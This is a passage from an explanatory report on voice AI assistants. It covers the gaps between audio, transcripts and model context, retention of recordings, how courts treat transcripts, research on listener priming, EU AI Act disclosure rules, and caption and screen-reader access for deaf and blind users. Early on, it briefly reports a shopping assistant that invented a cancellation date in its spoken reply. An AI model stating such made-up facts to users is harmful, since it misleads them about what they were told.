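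A screenshot of the transcript has the opposite problem, because it keeps a written tag but loses the acted voice. If the playwright wants strangers to understand either record on its own, both the sound and the text need to mark whose words are being spoken.

### Which record to trust for which question

People may also want to know, days later, what the assistant said. The team whose shopping assistant invented a cancellation date raised this with OpenAI in its bug report, *gpt-realtime-2 Produces Nonsense Spoken Responses*. The team asked which output is authoritative if the transcript and the audio differ, and how researchers should make sure that their logs match what participants heard.

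Whether the sound or the text counts depends on what the person asking wants to find out. The best evidence of what somebody heard is a recording of what their device played, rather than of everything the server sent. If a participant heard the assistant mention a cancellation, the assistant told them about it, regardless of what the log contains.

If the reply was written before it was spoken, the text is the better guide to what the system was meant to say. Otherwise, the best guides are the user's request and the developer's instructions.

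What the assistant treats as said depends on the copy of the conversation that the model works from. After a failed truncation, that copy does not match the audio that was played, but it is still the right place to check why the assistant never repeated its warning.

The recording, the written reply and the working copy can all differ without any of them being faulty. If the playwright interrupts a cascade after "flu", the recording ends there, but the written reply includes the correction, which the working copy should omit if the truncation succeeded. An investigator who had only one of these records could easily be wrong about the other two.

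None of these records is enough to tell whether the assistant meant the line, so anyone who keeps the line should keep the playwright's request with it.

### The recording expires first

In practice, people often can't choose between the sound and the text. OpenAI keeps the audio clips from ChatGPT's Live and Advanced conversations for only 30 days, but the transcript stays in the chat history after that. The company's help page gives no similar time limit for the transcript.

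If the playwright's daughter finds the conversation six weeks later and asks whether the assistant really recommended antibiotics, the transcript will usually be all that is left. It then becomes the main evidence only because the recording is gone, even though OpenAI warns that it is not a verbatim record.

Under the Standard option, OpenAI normally deletes the user's audio even if the transcription fails, which could leave no record of what the user asked for.

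When a user deletes a chat, OpenAI deletes its audio clips within 30 days. It makes exceptions for legal, security and safety reasons, and for clips that the user chose to share for training and that OpenAI has already separated from the account. Archiving a chat only removes it from the sidebar.

Short retention protects privacy, and many users would not want a company to keep recordings of their voice for years. But it also means anyone who expects a dispute has to act within the month. A business that runs its own voice agent can set its own retention period, and could keep recordings of calls about money or health longer than the rest.

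### What courts do

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, has suggested wording for judges to read to juries in criminal trials, *2.6 Transcript of Recording in English* (last updated on 13 July 2026). Jurors receive a transcript to help them identify the speakers and follow the recording, but the judge tells them that "the recording is the evidence, not the transcript", and that if the two differ, they must go by what they hear.

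The drafting committee recommends reading the instruction to jurors immediately before the recording plays. The judge should also remind them to disregard anything in the transcript that they don't hear, and the court should take the transcripts back afterwards. The version for civil trials, also called *2.6 Transcript of Recording in English*, cites appeal decisions that treat the recording as the evidence and the transcript as an aid to understanding it.

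By this standard, the invented cancellation would count as part of the conversation if it were in a recording, even though it isn't in the log. A correction that appears in the transcript but was never played would not count.

The rule changes when the recording is in a foreign language. According to the Ninth Circuit's *2.8 Disputed Transcript of Recording in Foreign Language*, jurors should rely only on the English translation, even if they know the other language. In *U.S. v. Fuentes-Montijo*, which involved recorded conversations in Spanish, the judge first told the jury that the tapes were the evidence, but corrected this on the sixth day of the trial. The judge explained that every juror can tell what is being said on an English recording as well as the person who prepared the transcript, but that this wasn't true of the Spanish ones.

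The recording has priority because the people deciding the case can check it themselves. A deaf user of a voice assistant can't check the sound, so giving it priority would leave them dependent on someone else's account of it.

Jurors in a dispute over the radio play would need the playwright's request as well as the quack's line, so which excerpt they get could matter more than whether they hear it or read it.

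### How a transcript can change what people hear

Telling jurors to trust their ears works only if the transcript hasn't influenced what they hear. The phonetician Fraser (2018) tested this in *‘Assisting’ listeners to hear words that aren’t there*, using a minute of a secret recording from an Australian murder trial. The sound was very poor, as it often is in secret recordings.

Fraser analysed the answers of 76 native English speakers with average or better hearing. They first listened as often as they liked and wrote down what they heard, knowing only that the recording might be "forensic". Almost all wrote "money" at one point, but otherwise their transcripts differed widely.

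Software then divided the participants at random into two groups, and each group listened again for a particular phrase. One group listened for "Adelaide bank account", which Fraser had made up because a few syllables in the recording vaguely resembled it. The other listened for "At the start we made a pact", which came from the police transcript and which earlier research had found to be inaccurate. Participants could then transcribe the recording again, and 61 did.

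The table gives the results for the part of the recording where each phrase was supposed to be.

| | "Adelaide bank account" | "At the start we made a pact" |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the full phrase before anyone suggested it | 1 of 76 | 0 of 76 |
| Definitely heard it after the suggestion | 25 of 37 | 6 of 39 |
| Thought they heard it after the suggestion | 12 of 37 | 5 of 39 |
| Wrote the full phrase in the second transcript | 24 of 30 | 7 of 31 |

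Everyone who received the made-up phrase reported hearing it. Listening a second time can explain only a little of this, because 4 of the 31 people (13%) in the group listening for the pact wrote "Adelaide bank account" on their second attempt, compared with 80% of those who had seen the phrase.

The suggestion affected other words too. The Adelaide phrase was not supposed to be in the first quarter of the recording, but the share of people who wrote "bank" there rose from 2 of 76 before seeing the phrase to 11 of 30 afterward. Some participants said they could hear more now that they knew the recording was about a bank account.

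The police phrase persuaded fewer people, but it had serious consequences. Fraser explains in another paper that the case depended on what kind of pact the defendant had made. An agreement to commit the murder would make him equally guilty of it, while an agreement to conceal it would be a lesser crime. The words "at the start" suggested that he had agreed to the murder itself.

Fraser and Kinoshita (2021), in *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming*, report that listeners' confidence is a poor guide to whether they have heard correctly. The University of Melbourne's *Forensic audio in context* describes a test that used audio in which nobody was speaking. Before seeing any suggestions, only 10 participants (6.6%) had any opinion about what the words might be, and no two of them wrote the same thing. The phrases the researchers then suggested had a strong effect.

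A voice assistant normally speaks far more clearly than a suspect on a secret recording. Fraser cautions against concluding that people will hear whatever they are told to, and says listeners can be highly discerning under some conditions. A wrong caption is unlikely to make someone in a quiet room mishear a whole sentence. The risk seems greater with a bad telephone line, a noisy car or a recording in which both parties talk at once. In those conditions, a caption that reads "can" might make a listener miss "can't".

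A developer checking a disputed recording should listen to it and write down the words before opening the transcript. It would be better still to give the recording to someone who hasn't heard about the dispute.

Speaker labels might influence listeners too. Fraser and Loakes point out that the transcripts given to Australian juries also attribute each utterance to a speaker. If an echo put the quack's line under the label "You", someone replaying a muffled recording might believe they were hearing the playwright. Fraser's 2018 experiment tested words, not labels, so this is only a possibility.

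### What EU law requires of a voice

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act regulates a related kind of mark, which shows that a voice or a text comes from an AI. Most of its rules have applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission explains how it interprets them in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026).

Three of the duties in Article 50 could affect a voice assistant:

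- Article 50(1) requires companies that provide interactive AI systems to design them so that people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.
- Article 50(2) requires providers to put machine-readable marks in audio, images, video and text that their systems generate.
- Article 50(4) requires those who use AI professionally to disclose deep fakes. It also covers some published text on matters of public interest.

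The AI Omnibus, a 2026 regulation that amended the Act, extended the deadline for machine-readable marks to 2 December 2026 for providers whose generative systems were on the market before 2 August that year. A voice assistant that also generates content gets the extra time for those marks, but not for telling people that they are talking to an AI.

Article 50(5) requires that people receive the information by their first interaction with the system or their first exposure to the content. The Commission applies this to each new person, so if the playwright's daughter takes over the tablet and starts talking to the assistant, that counts as her first interaction even though her parent has used it many times. A disclosure at the beginning of AI-generated content isn't enough if people are likely to miss the beginning, and the Commission wants another one later where possible.

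The information also has to be clear and distinguishable. The Commission takes "clear" to mean that people, including those with disabilities, can notice, understand and access the information, and "distinguishable" to mean that they can easily tell it apart from other information. A notice in the terms of use or deep in a menu does not meet this requirement.

For voice conversations, the Commission suggests a spoken statement at the start, such as "This is an AI-powered assistant". A tone can help, particularly for people with impaired vision, but isn't enough on its own. A general reference to an "assistant" is too ambiguous, so the speaker label "Assistant", which many chat programs use, wouldn't be an adequate disclosure by itself.

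One prominent notice is likely to be enough in most conversations. The Commission expects reminders in riskier ones, including those with children, those that give health advice and those in which users may become emotionally attached. It also warns against giving so many notices that people stop paying attention to them. A spoken label would cause the same problem in the radio play.

Article 50 refers to other law on accessibility and adds no requirements of its own. The Commission names two directives, one on public bodies' websites and apps and the other on products and services, and leaves companies to work out whether these apply to them. As good practice, it recommends combining text, sound and visual signs.

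The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. When the Commission approved the guidelines' content in July, it said they would apply only after formal adoption in all languages (European Commission, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission*, 2026). The Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, offers 23 language versions and describes the guidelines as adopted. The Act's duties have applied since August regardless of the guidelines' status, with fines of up to 15 million euros or, for companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

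Independent experts drafted a separate code of practice, which appeared on 10 June 2026. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, signing is voluntary, and the code covers the machine-readable marks and the labels for deep fakes and published text, but not the duty to tell people they are talking to an AI.

The law firm Freshfields notes that the code specifies an audible disclaimer for audio-only content. Dignited's *EU AI Act Now Requires Visible Labels on Deepfakes and AI-Generated Content* adds that the disclaimer should be in plain language, come at the start, and be repeated in live or long recordings. The requirement evidently exists because a visible label does not help someone who is only listening.

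### Saying "I am an AI" and marking a role

These rules support the argument about written labels, but they concern whether the speaker is an AI, not whether it means what it says. "This is an AI-powered assistant" is true during both the quack's line and the correction, so it can't help a listener tell which claim is sincere. A human actor playing the quack would need no AI disclosure, but a passerby could misunderstand the line just as badly.

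The Commission recommends reminding users that they are talking to an AI when the system changes its role during an interaction. It doesn't define such a change, and may mean something like a sales assistant that starts handling complaints. Article 50 doesn't require an announcement when a character starts or stops speaking.

The law does take fiction into account when it deals with deep fakes. These are AI-generated or manipulated images, sound or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission extends this definition to people who could plausibly exist, so an invented doctor isn't automatically exempt. But AI voices for fictional characters in audiobooks, games or animation are not deep fakes if nobody is deceived about who the narrators are. A broadcast of the radio play that openly credited the AI voice probably wouldn't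 be a deep fake either.

If part of the play did count as a deep fake, the producer would have to disclose the use of AI. As long as the play was evidently fiction, the producer could do so in a way that doesn't spoil the audience's enjoyment. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, notes that there is no detailed guidance on what this means in practice. Where a work both entertains and informs, the Commission wants the full label. A public health programme that used the quack to teach people about antibiotics would therefore have to put the full label on any deep fake, and listeners could still be unsure which voice to believe.

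A misplaced role tag can also interfere with an AI disclosure. The Commission expects an interactive system to disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks what it is. The assistant in the sea captain's app does so aloud, but a user who reads the answer under the captain's name may take it for another line in the story.

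## What deaf and hard-of-hearing readers need from captions

When an AI assistant playing a sea captain in an app breaks character to say that it is an AI, a hearing user may notice that the captain's growl has gone, but a deaf user sees only the answer under the captain's name.

The radio play can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the assistant marks the quack only by wheezing his line, then gives the correction in its normal voice. Plain captions show both sentences under one name, so a deaf reader sees a single speaker make a false medical claim and then contradict it. Arroyo Chavez, Feanny and colleagues (2024) write in *How Users Experience Closed Captions on Live Television* that captions replace accent, tone and timbre with standard written words.

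Some caption readers also listen to the audio. *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (Thompson, Waller and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 216 regular caption users in the United States, most of them deaf or hard of hearing. About 57% use sound along with captions at least some of the time, and 28% always have it on. An acted voice might help some of these people, but an app can't tell how much of the acting, such as a wheeze, a particular user hears.

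### What the words leave out

*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) gives some idea of how much a transcript can omit. Its benchmark, VoxParity, tests voice agents that answer calls, not deaf readers. In nearly all of its 183 scenarios, the caller's words stay the same while the delivery or the background changes, and that change alters what the agent should do. In one, a bank's customer says, "Oh yeah, sign me up for that, sounds amazing." The agent should start the enrolment if the customer is sincere, but record a refusal if the customer is being sarcastic.

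People who listened to the recordings picked the intended cue in 78% of 143 judgments, compared with 26% expected by chance. Whisper's transcripts left out many of these cues, including 35 of 36 second voices (such as someone telling the caller what to say) and 11 of 13 background sounds.

One system in the test worked only from these transcripts. On calls where the sound required a protective step, it carried out the routine request 58% of the time. The 28 systems that received the audio did so less often, but still 41% of the time.

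A written description of the voice helped a lot. On emotional calls where nobody had told the system what rule to apply, a text-only model with such a description scored 0.76 out of 1, while no system working from the audio without one scored above 0.57. The descriptions came from the test's own specifications, so they were more reliable than an app's guesses would be, and a language model is a poor stand-in for a deaf person. Still, the result suggests that a few words such as "[wheezing, as a quack doctor]" can restore much of what a transcript leaves out.

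### Telling speakers apart

Most research on showing who is speaking concerns conversations among several people in a room. In *SpeechCompass*, Dementyev, Parvaix and colleagues (2025) built a phone case with four microphones that detect where speech is coming from. They first surveyed 263 heavy users of captions, and 46% said one of their biggest problems was that captions merged different people's words. Only background noise bothered more of them (60%).

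The researchers then showed screenshots of possible designs to 494 frequent caption users. Of these, 60% thought text coloured by the direction of the speech would be valuable, and 70% thought the same of small symbols that point towards the speaker. The researchers' institution didn't allow them to record participants' hearing levels, so the number of deaf people in either survey is unknown.

In a lab study, eight deaf or hard-of-hearing people sat between two experimenters and followed their conversation through captions on a phone, with any hearing aids switched off. They rated coloured text 2.6 on average, on a scale from −3 to +3, and all eight liked it. Arrows averaged 1.1, and the other designs scored close to zero. With so few people, the differences between designs were not statistically significant. One participant liked being able to tell almost immediately that the speaker had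 changed.

That would help in the radio play too, but the assistant's words all come from one loudspeaker, so an app would have to choose the colour from a role tag. It would also need a second way to show the role for readers who choose their own caption colours. About 10% of the people Thompson and colleagues surveyed set their captions to yellow, and they would miss a role marked only in yellow.

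Names did less well in an older experiment. Kushalnagar, Behm and colleagues (2018), in *RTTD-ID*, showed videos of three-person discussions to nine deaf and six hard-of-hearing people. One design put the speaker's name in the caption, another added a pointer to the speaker, and the third moved the caption next to the speaker. Of the participants, 73% preferred the pointer, 20% the names and 6% the moving captions. Some found the moving captions hard to read because the text kept disappearing and reappearing elsewhere.

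Kushalnagar and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which hard-of-hearing viewers found names useful but deaf viewers didn't. They suggest that names are of limited use because they don't show where the speaker is. That matters little for a voice assistant, since there is nobody to look at. But deaf viewers may have had other reasons for disliking names, so developers shouldn't assume that a name in brackets will work equally well for everyone.

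Research on where to put captions is harder to apply to voice assistants. *Tailored Real-time AR Captioning Interface for Enhancing Learning Experience* (Samaradiyakara, Pathirage and colleagues, 2025) tested augmented-reality glasses with 24 deaf and hard-of-hearing students aged 13 to 19. The students rated how well they understood a lesson from 1 to 5, averaging 4.4 with captions directly below the teacher's face and 3.3 with captions in the usual place at the bottom of the view. But the students were also lip-reading, which isn't possible with most voice assistants.

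A study of hearing people provides better evidence for names. In *VocalEyes*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked 20 participants at scripted meetings to name the current speaker from time to time. With plain captions in their glasses, participants were right 47.2% of the time. A marker over the speaker's face raised this to 62.0%, but the improvement was not statistically reliable. Names in the captions, together with a card showing the speaker's job and organisation, raised it to 71.5%. All the aids combined raised it to 87.3%.

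Names stay with the words after the reader looks away, but they have to be correct. In the condition with names but no marker, the system identified the speaker correctly only 76.3% of the time. Until people had introduced themselves, it labelled them "Unknown Speaker" instead of giving them a name that might be wrong. An assistant's app could similarly write "[role unclear]" when it can't determine whether the quack's lines have ended.

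In all these studies, each name or colour belonged to a different person. If the assistant plays both the quack and his patient, readers have to remember that the names belong to characters and that the same assistant is speaking for both. None of the experiments tested whether readers remember this.

### Time to read

Thompson and colleagues also used their survey to test the effect of delay. Participants rated clips of live television with the original captions and with captions from speech recognition software, each with and without a delay. The original captions lagged the sound by 8.5 seconds on average, and the researchers delayed the software's captions by two seconds. The table shows the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, from 4,832 viewings.

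| Captions | Quality | How much the viewer felt they understood |
|---|---|---|
| Television, in step with the sound | 5.09 | 5.65 |
| Television, original delay | 3.66 | 4.74 |
| Speech recognition, in step with the sound | 5.20 | 5.70 |
| Speech recognition, two-second delay | 4.81 | 5.49 |

Hard-of-hearing viewers rated the television captions about two points lower because of the delay. The delay bothered deaf viewers less, perhaps because fewer of them were comparing the captions with the audio as they listened.

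Delay matters more in a conversation, because the reader may answer. Say the quack's line takes two seconds and the correction begins half a second later. If the captions are two seconds late and a deaf playwright replies as soon as the quack's full line appears, the app will stop the correction after a second and a half, before any of it has appeared in the captions.

This is a reason not to hold back a caption until its role tag is ready. An app could show the words at once and add the tag later, but readers who had already moved on might miss the tag.

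Accuracy only partly explained viewers' ratings. The original television captions had an average word error rate of 33.8%, about twice the 17.2% of the speech recognition captions, yet viewers rated the two almost equally when both were synchronized with the sound. Word error rate accounted for about 47% of the variation in ratings between clips with television captions, but 15% between clips with speech recognition captions. A score that includes speaker labels and punctuation explained the ratings no better, although missing speaker labels were among the speech recognition software's most common faults.

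Missing speaker labels hardly lowered television viewers' ratings of the captions, possibly because viewers can often see who is speaking. People using a voice assistant don't have that visual cue. Viewers also can't lower their rating for an error they don't notice, such as "can" in place of "can't".

Labels also take time to read. Arroyo Chavez and colleagues note that American captioning guidelines assumed deaf and hard-of-hearing people would read about 140 words a minute, while hearing people keep up with speech at 170. At those speeds, the 14 words of the quack's line and the correction take five seconds to hear and six to read. Adding "[quack doctor]" and "[assistant]" raises the reading time to just over seven seconds. The extra second seems worthwhile here, but in a quick exchange between two characters, a label on every line could make the reader fall behind.

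Some readers want very little text on the screen at once. When Samaradiyakara and colleagues asked eight teenage students to sketch their ideal captions, six drew no more than two lines of three words each. A two-word label such as "[quack doctor]" would take up a third of that space. The students mainly used sign language and found written Sinhala difficult, so fluent readers may not share their preference, but it is still a good reason to keep role names short.

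### Tone, emotion and styled text

Captions can also be designed to show how somebody speaks. In December 2024, Google added a feature called Expressive Captions to Android's automatic captions. It puts some forceful speech in capitals and labels sounds such as sighs and gasps.

Capitals or a tone label might show that something about the quack's line is unusual, but they could also mislead. If the quack shouts and the caption reads "ANTIBIOTICS CURE THE FLU", it looks like a claim the assistant feels strongly about. The label "[excited]" describes the delivery but doesn't show that the excitement belongs to a character. Tone is useful only once the reader knows which role is speaking.

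Automatic labels for emotion may also be wrong. Mangla used a Gemini model to check whether recordings conveyed the intended cue, and the model agreed with human listeners on only a third of the 61 clips that both judged. In another part of his study, a model asked to describe a caller's voice often understated the emotion.

Deaf and hard-of-hearing people disagree about how much information about sounds they want in captions. In *CapTune* (2025), nine of the 12 people who tried a system for customising captions of sounds were dissatisfied with such captions in mainstream media. But Arroyo Chavez and colleagues describe research in which extra information about music and sound effects appealed more to hard-of-hearing viewers than to deaf viewers, some of whom reacted negatively.

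Studies of styled text conflict too. Thompson and colleagues cite one by Berke and colleagues in which participants preferred the familiar look of closed captions in small-group conversations. Participants in another study, by de Lacerda Pataca and colleagues, preferred styles they could customise, and found that these made captions easier to read and emotions easier to understand. A follow-up found differences between users in North America and South Korea. Different tasks may explain some of the disagreement, since a style that suits a film could be tiring in a meeting.

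Italics did poorly in two tests by Samaradiyakara and colleagues. In one, the 24 students used different styles to follow a text word by word, and rated coloured words 4.5 out of 5 for ease of following, italics 2.2 and bold 1.9. In the other, the styles marked words that the speech recogniser had transcribed with low confidence, and italics scored 2.6 for clarity, compared with 4.2 for a red squiggly underline. Both tests used Sinhala script and neither marked a character's speech, so they are only weak evidence that readers of English captions might overlook an italic role tag.

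To get around this disagreement, Thompson and colleagues suggest that captions should carry as much information as possible and the viewer's own device should control how it is shown. An assistant's app could store the quack's name and the fact that he is performing, then let one reader see the name in brackets and another see a coloured bar beside the text. Readers would probably use such settings, since nearly half of the people in the survey moved their captions and most changed the size of the text or the length of the lines.

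### Hidden captions, missing questions and summaries

Gemini Live and ChatGPT's Advanced option leave captions off until the user selects a button. This is a minor preference for a hearing person, but a deaf person who starts a conversation may see an animation and not know that the assistant is talking. By the time they find the button, they may have missed a spoken notice that they are talking to an AI or that it is about to play a character, such as a quack doctor. An app could avoid this by turning captions on whenever the phone's caption setting is on.

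Some evidence supports leaving the user's words out of the captions. When Samaradiyakara and colleagues tested ways of showing students their own speech, 13 of the 24 preferred not to see it. Several found it distracting, and one said they already knew what they had said. Eight preferred to see it in a separate place and a different colour, and one of them said this helped them catch mistakes.

In the classroom, though, the teacher understood the students without the transcript, whereas an assistant built as a cascade answers whatever text the speech recogniser produces. If the screen shows "quick doctor", the user can correct the request before the scene goes wrong. It therefore makes sense to show the user's words by default, separately from the assistant's, with an option to hide them.

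An app might instead show only the key points of what the assistant says. Captioners have long shortened speech to give people time to read it, and Arroyo Chavez and colleagues report that a full transcript isn't a main priority for many deaf television viewers, who also want to watch the picture. But other studies support captioning every word. Thompson and colleagues cite one in which deaf and hard-of-hearing users preferred word-for-word captions with a short delay to edited ones with a longer delay. In another study, slowing down the video and keeping every word helped viewers more than having a language model shorten the captions.

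A voice assistant can slow down more easily than a live broadcast can. A summary, however, may remove the words that mark a role. "Antibiotics don't work against flu" would be a sensible summary of the quack's turn, but it would tell a deaf playwright nothing about the line they had asked for. If the summary kept the line but dropped the correction, it would present a joke as medical advice.

### Speaking and signing to an assistant

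Captions let deaf and hard-of-hearing people read what a voice assistant says, but don't help it understand their speech. Many deaf people who speak have accents that speech recognisers handle badly. For *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants* (2026), DeVries, Okosi and colleagues recruited 20 deaf or hard-of-hearing people who used their voice or were interested in speaking to an assistant. Seven already spoke to a device at home, and only one of those seven said it always understood them.

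Each of the 20 participants gave commands to Amazon's Alexa in three ways, using a device that captioned Alexa's replies. They spoke directly to Alexa, spoke while a researcher in another room repeated their words more clearly, and used a touchscreen on which a language model suggested commands. Usability ratings didn't differ significantly between speech and touch, and opinions of each method varied. With so few participants, this doesn't establish that the methods are equally good. DeVries and colleagues conclude that assistants will have to recognise deaf speech themselves.

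Until they do, typing is the safer way to make a request whose wording matters. It is three to four times slower than speaking, according to DeVries and colleagues, but it leaves an exact record.

Other deaf people would rather sign. In an earlier study by Tran and colleagues, which DeVries and colleagues summarise, 23 deaf participants controlled a smart home in American Sign Language while a hidden person interpreted their signs. Signing scored 71.6 out of 100 for usability, ahead of Alexa's touchscreen (61.4) and smart-home apps (56.3). Because a person interpreted the signs, signing's score reflects what users would like rather than what current software can do. In a second study, participants got their hands dirty in a kitchen and then tried signing and touch. They strongly preferred signing, and 85% were highly interested in an assistant that understood it.

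These studies covered commands rather than performances. Signers often shift their body and gaze to show that they are quoting or playing someone, so an assistant that could sign its answers could mark the quack in a way that plain captions can't.

### What accessibility rules require

The two main caption requirements in W3C's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) apply to "synchronized media", which usually means video with sound. Criterion 1.2.2 requires captions for recorded sound, and criterion 1.2.4 requires them for live sound. W3C explains that captions should identify who is speaking as well as give the words, and that the live criterion is meant for broadcasts rather than two-way calls.

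An audio-only conversation with an assistant probably falls outside both criteria. If the playwright publishes a video of the finished scene on a website that follows WCAG, 1.2.2 applies, and the captions should distinguish the quack from the assistant. A live show with an AI presenter would come under 1.2.4.

In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires captions on nearly all television programmes. As Arroyo Chavez and colleagues explain, the FCC judges caption quality by placement, timing, accuracy and completeness, but sets no numerical score. Its accuracy standard covers information that viewers can't see for themselves, such as who is speaking. These rules would apply to the radio play if a channel adapted it for television, but not to the conversation in which the playwright wrote it.

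The European Accessibility Act, which has applied since June 2025, comes closest to covering voice assistants. It is one of the two directives the European Commission mentions in its guidelines on AI transparency. The Act covers listed consumer products and services, including smartphones and their operating systems, online shopping and banking. Listed products must give information through more than one sense and offer an alternative to spoken input.

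AI assistants aren't listed separately. An assistant built into a phone's operating system or a bank's app is probably covered as part of that product, but it is less clear whether a stand-alone chat app is covered. Even where the Act applies, a text version of the assistant's speech could meet the requirement to provide information through a second sense without labelling the quack's line.

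## What blind and deafblind users need from labels

A blind playwright can hear the quack wheeze, so an acted voice marks the role for them as well as for a sighted listener. Written labels are harder for blind people to access. They usually read a screen with a screen reader, a program that turns text into speech or braille, and it leaves out some of the marks that captioners rely on. This matters most in the saved transcript, which doesn't preserve the acted voice.

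### How a page becomes speech or braille

A web page's code divides its text into elements, such as headings, links and buttons. The browser uses this code to draw the visible page and to build an invisible version, the accessibility tree, which lists each piece of text with the kind of element it belongs to. The screen reader works through this tree, adds a word or two for the elements it recognises ("heading", "link"), and sends the result to a speech synthesiser, a braille display or both. A braille display is a row of cells with small pins that rise to form the characters.

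A mark can therefore get lost in the browser or in the screen reader, and italics get lost in both. TPGi's *Screen Readers support for text level HTML semantics* (2023) reports tests of five screen readers: JAWS, NVDA and Narrator on Windows, and VoiceOver on the Mac and the iPhone. The browsers left the standard code for emphasis, the `em` element, out of the accessibility tree. When the developer marked the emphasis more explicitly, the browsers passed it on, but all five screen readers ignored it.

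HTML, the language of web pages, has an element for an "alternate voice", `i`, which seems suited to marking someone else's words. *JAWS HTML Support* (Faulkner and Coleman, last updated in May 2026) reports that the JAWS screen reader reads the words inside it as ordinary text. *VoiceOver on Mac HTML Support* (Morrison, Faulkner and Snow) and *NVDA HTML Support* (Faulkner and Lemon) report the same for those screen readers.

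NVDA announced emphasis by default for a while. James Teh, one of its developers, wrote that this was "extremely unpopular with users" and led to many complaints about version 2015.4, because web authors use emphasis far too often. Spoken marks in an assistant could draw similar complaints unless they usually mean something to the listener.

Users can turn the announcement of text styles back on. When TPGi tested this, every desktop screen reader announced "italic", but VoiceOver on the iPhone still did not indicate the italics. This matters because many people talk to an assistant on their phones. Even users who hear "italic" before the quack's line face the same ambiguity as sighted readers.

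### Colour, position, names and code

The table shows how each screen reader, on its default settings, handled several ways of marking the quack's line on a web page in the three most recent sets of tests. The last row follows from the fact that screen readers read ordinary text aloud.

| Mark | NVDA | JAWS | VoiceOver on the Mac |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italics | words only | words only | words only |
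| Block quotation | announces a block quote | announces a block quote | words only |
| Highlighting | "highlighted" before, "out of highlighted" after | words only | "highlighted" |
| An "article" with a name in the code | words only | name and "article" before, name and "article end" after | "article" |
| A name written in the text | the name | the name | the name |

Steve Faulkner worked on all three sets of tests and wrote TPGi's article, so they aren't independent checks on one another. A separate test, Roselli's *Blockquotes in Screen Readers* (2023), supports the row on block quotations. VoiceOver did not indicate block quotations on the Mac or the iPad, and neither did Narrator or TalkBack, the screen reader on Android phones. Orca, a screen reader for Linux, announced "block quote" before the text and "leaving block quote" after it. An announcement at the end would help here by separating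 the quack's line from the correction.

The code for a block quotation is also wrong for a character's line, because it marks text from another source and the assistant has just made the line up. The code would suit the pharmacy leaflet better.

An "article" is an element for a self-contained piece of a page, such as a comment or a post. A developer could put the quack's line in one and attach a name that only screen readers use:

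```html
<article aria-label="Quack doctor">Antibiotics cure the flu.</article>
<article aria-label="Assistant">That's false. A virus causes flu.</article>
```

Going by the tests, a JAWS user who moves through the first line with the arrow keys would hear "Quack doctor, article, Antibiotics cure the flu, Quack doctor, article end", which adds seven words of label to four words of speech. An NVDA user would hear only the four words, unless they had turned on article announcements in the settings.

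Support also changes over time. In 2023, JAWS read highlighted text in a different voice and announced where it began and ended, but in the 2026 tests it did not indicate the highlighting at all. A developer who relied on highlighting as a role tag would have lost that tag for JAWS users without changing any code.

A screen reader can announce a colour, but this doesn't tell a blind user which role the colour marks. With style reporting on, JAWS announced a yellow background, and VoiceOver on the Mac described highlighted text as "black on yellow".

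A screen reader follows the order of the text in the code and doesn't convey that a message is indented or sits on the right of the window. If an app separates the user from the assistant only by the side of the screen, a blind reader gets the playwright's request and the quack's answer as one run of sentences. The app also needs to label the messages "You" and "Assistant" in text, even if it hides those labels from sighted readers.

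A name in ordinary text needs no special support. It is available in both speech and braille, and it stays with the line when somebody copies it into an email. Whether the user hears the brackets around the name depends on their punctuation setting. An old W3C draft recommends putting an element's meaning in the text if the element is poorly supported and people need that meaning to understand the content.

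### What WCAG asks for

WCAG's criterion 1.3.1, as quoted on Volkmann's website, covers information, structure and relationships "conveyed through presentation". These must also be available in the text or in a form that software can find in the code. An app that indents the quack's line to show his role must therefore also give the role in words or in code. Criterion 1.3.2 does the same for the order of content when that order affects its meaning.

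This protection has two gaps. First, the criterion covers only information that the page already presents, so an app that shows both sentences about antibiotics in one plain message, without marking the roles, doesn't violate it. Second, a mark can count as accessible even if few people hear it. TPGi argues that italics created with a style sheet are acceptable under 1.3.1 because screen readers can announce them once the user turns that on. On this reading, a developer could meet the criterion by marking the quack with italics alone, even though most blind readers would miss the mark.

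Criterion 1.4.1 forbids using colour as "the only visual means" of conveying information. W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.1 Use of Color (Level A)* explains that the criterion aims to give all sighted people access to what the colour shows, and that the guideline containing 1.3.1 covers access through software. A yellow caption with a small mask beside it could therefore satisfy 1.4.1 and still be useless to someone using a screen reader. Starting the yellow caption with "[quack doctor]" instead would meet both criteria.

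Criterion 4.1.3 requires that a screen reader be able to announce certain messages without moving the user from their place on the page. W3C's *Understanding SC 4.1.3 Status Messages (Level AA)* limits these to messages about the result of an action, waiting, progress or errors. "Listening" or "The connection has dropped" would qualify. The assistant's reply probably wouldn't, just as a list of search results doesn't, although the message "18 results returned" does. A contributor to the mailing list of WebAIM, an American web accessibility organisation, takes the same view of live chat in general.

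So no WCAG criterion settles whether a screen reader should read out the captions of a voice that the user can already hear.

### Two voices at once

ChatGPT's Live option prints its reply in the chat while it speaks. If the developer makes that part of the page a live region, the screen reader automatically announces new text there. The blind playwright then hears "Antibiotics cure the flu" from the assistant and, a moment later, from the screen reader. The screen reader may repeat the false claim just as the assistant corrects it.

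The overlap can also affect the conversation. OpenAI says audio from another speaker can make ChatGPT interrupt people or stop talking. If the microphone picks up the screen reader, the assistant may mistake the screen reader's voice for the user's, stop before the correction and respond to a claim the playwright never made. As with an echo, headphones should prevent this.

A live region's politeness setting doesn't stop a screen reader from talking over the assistant. A "polite" region waits until the screen reader has finished what it is reading, while an "assertive" one can interrupt. But the assistant's voice is sound from another program, so the screen reader doesn't wait for it. The software company Infinum notes in its handbook that a log, the region type meant for chats, is polite by default, and that stating the setting again can make some software announce the text twice. The playwright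 would then hear the quack three times, once from the assistant and twice from the screen reader.

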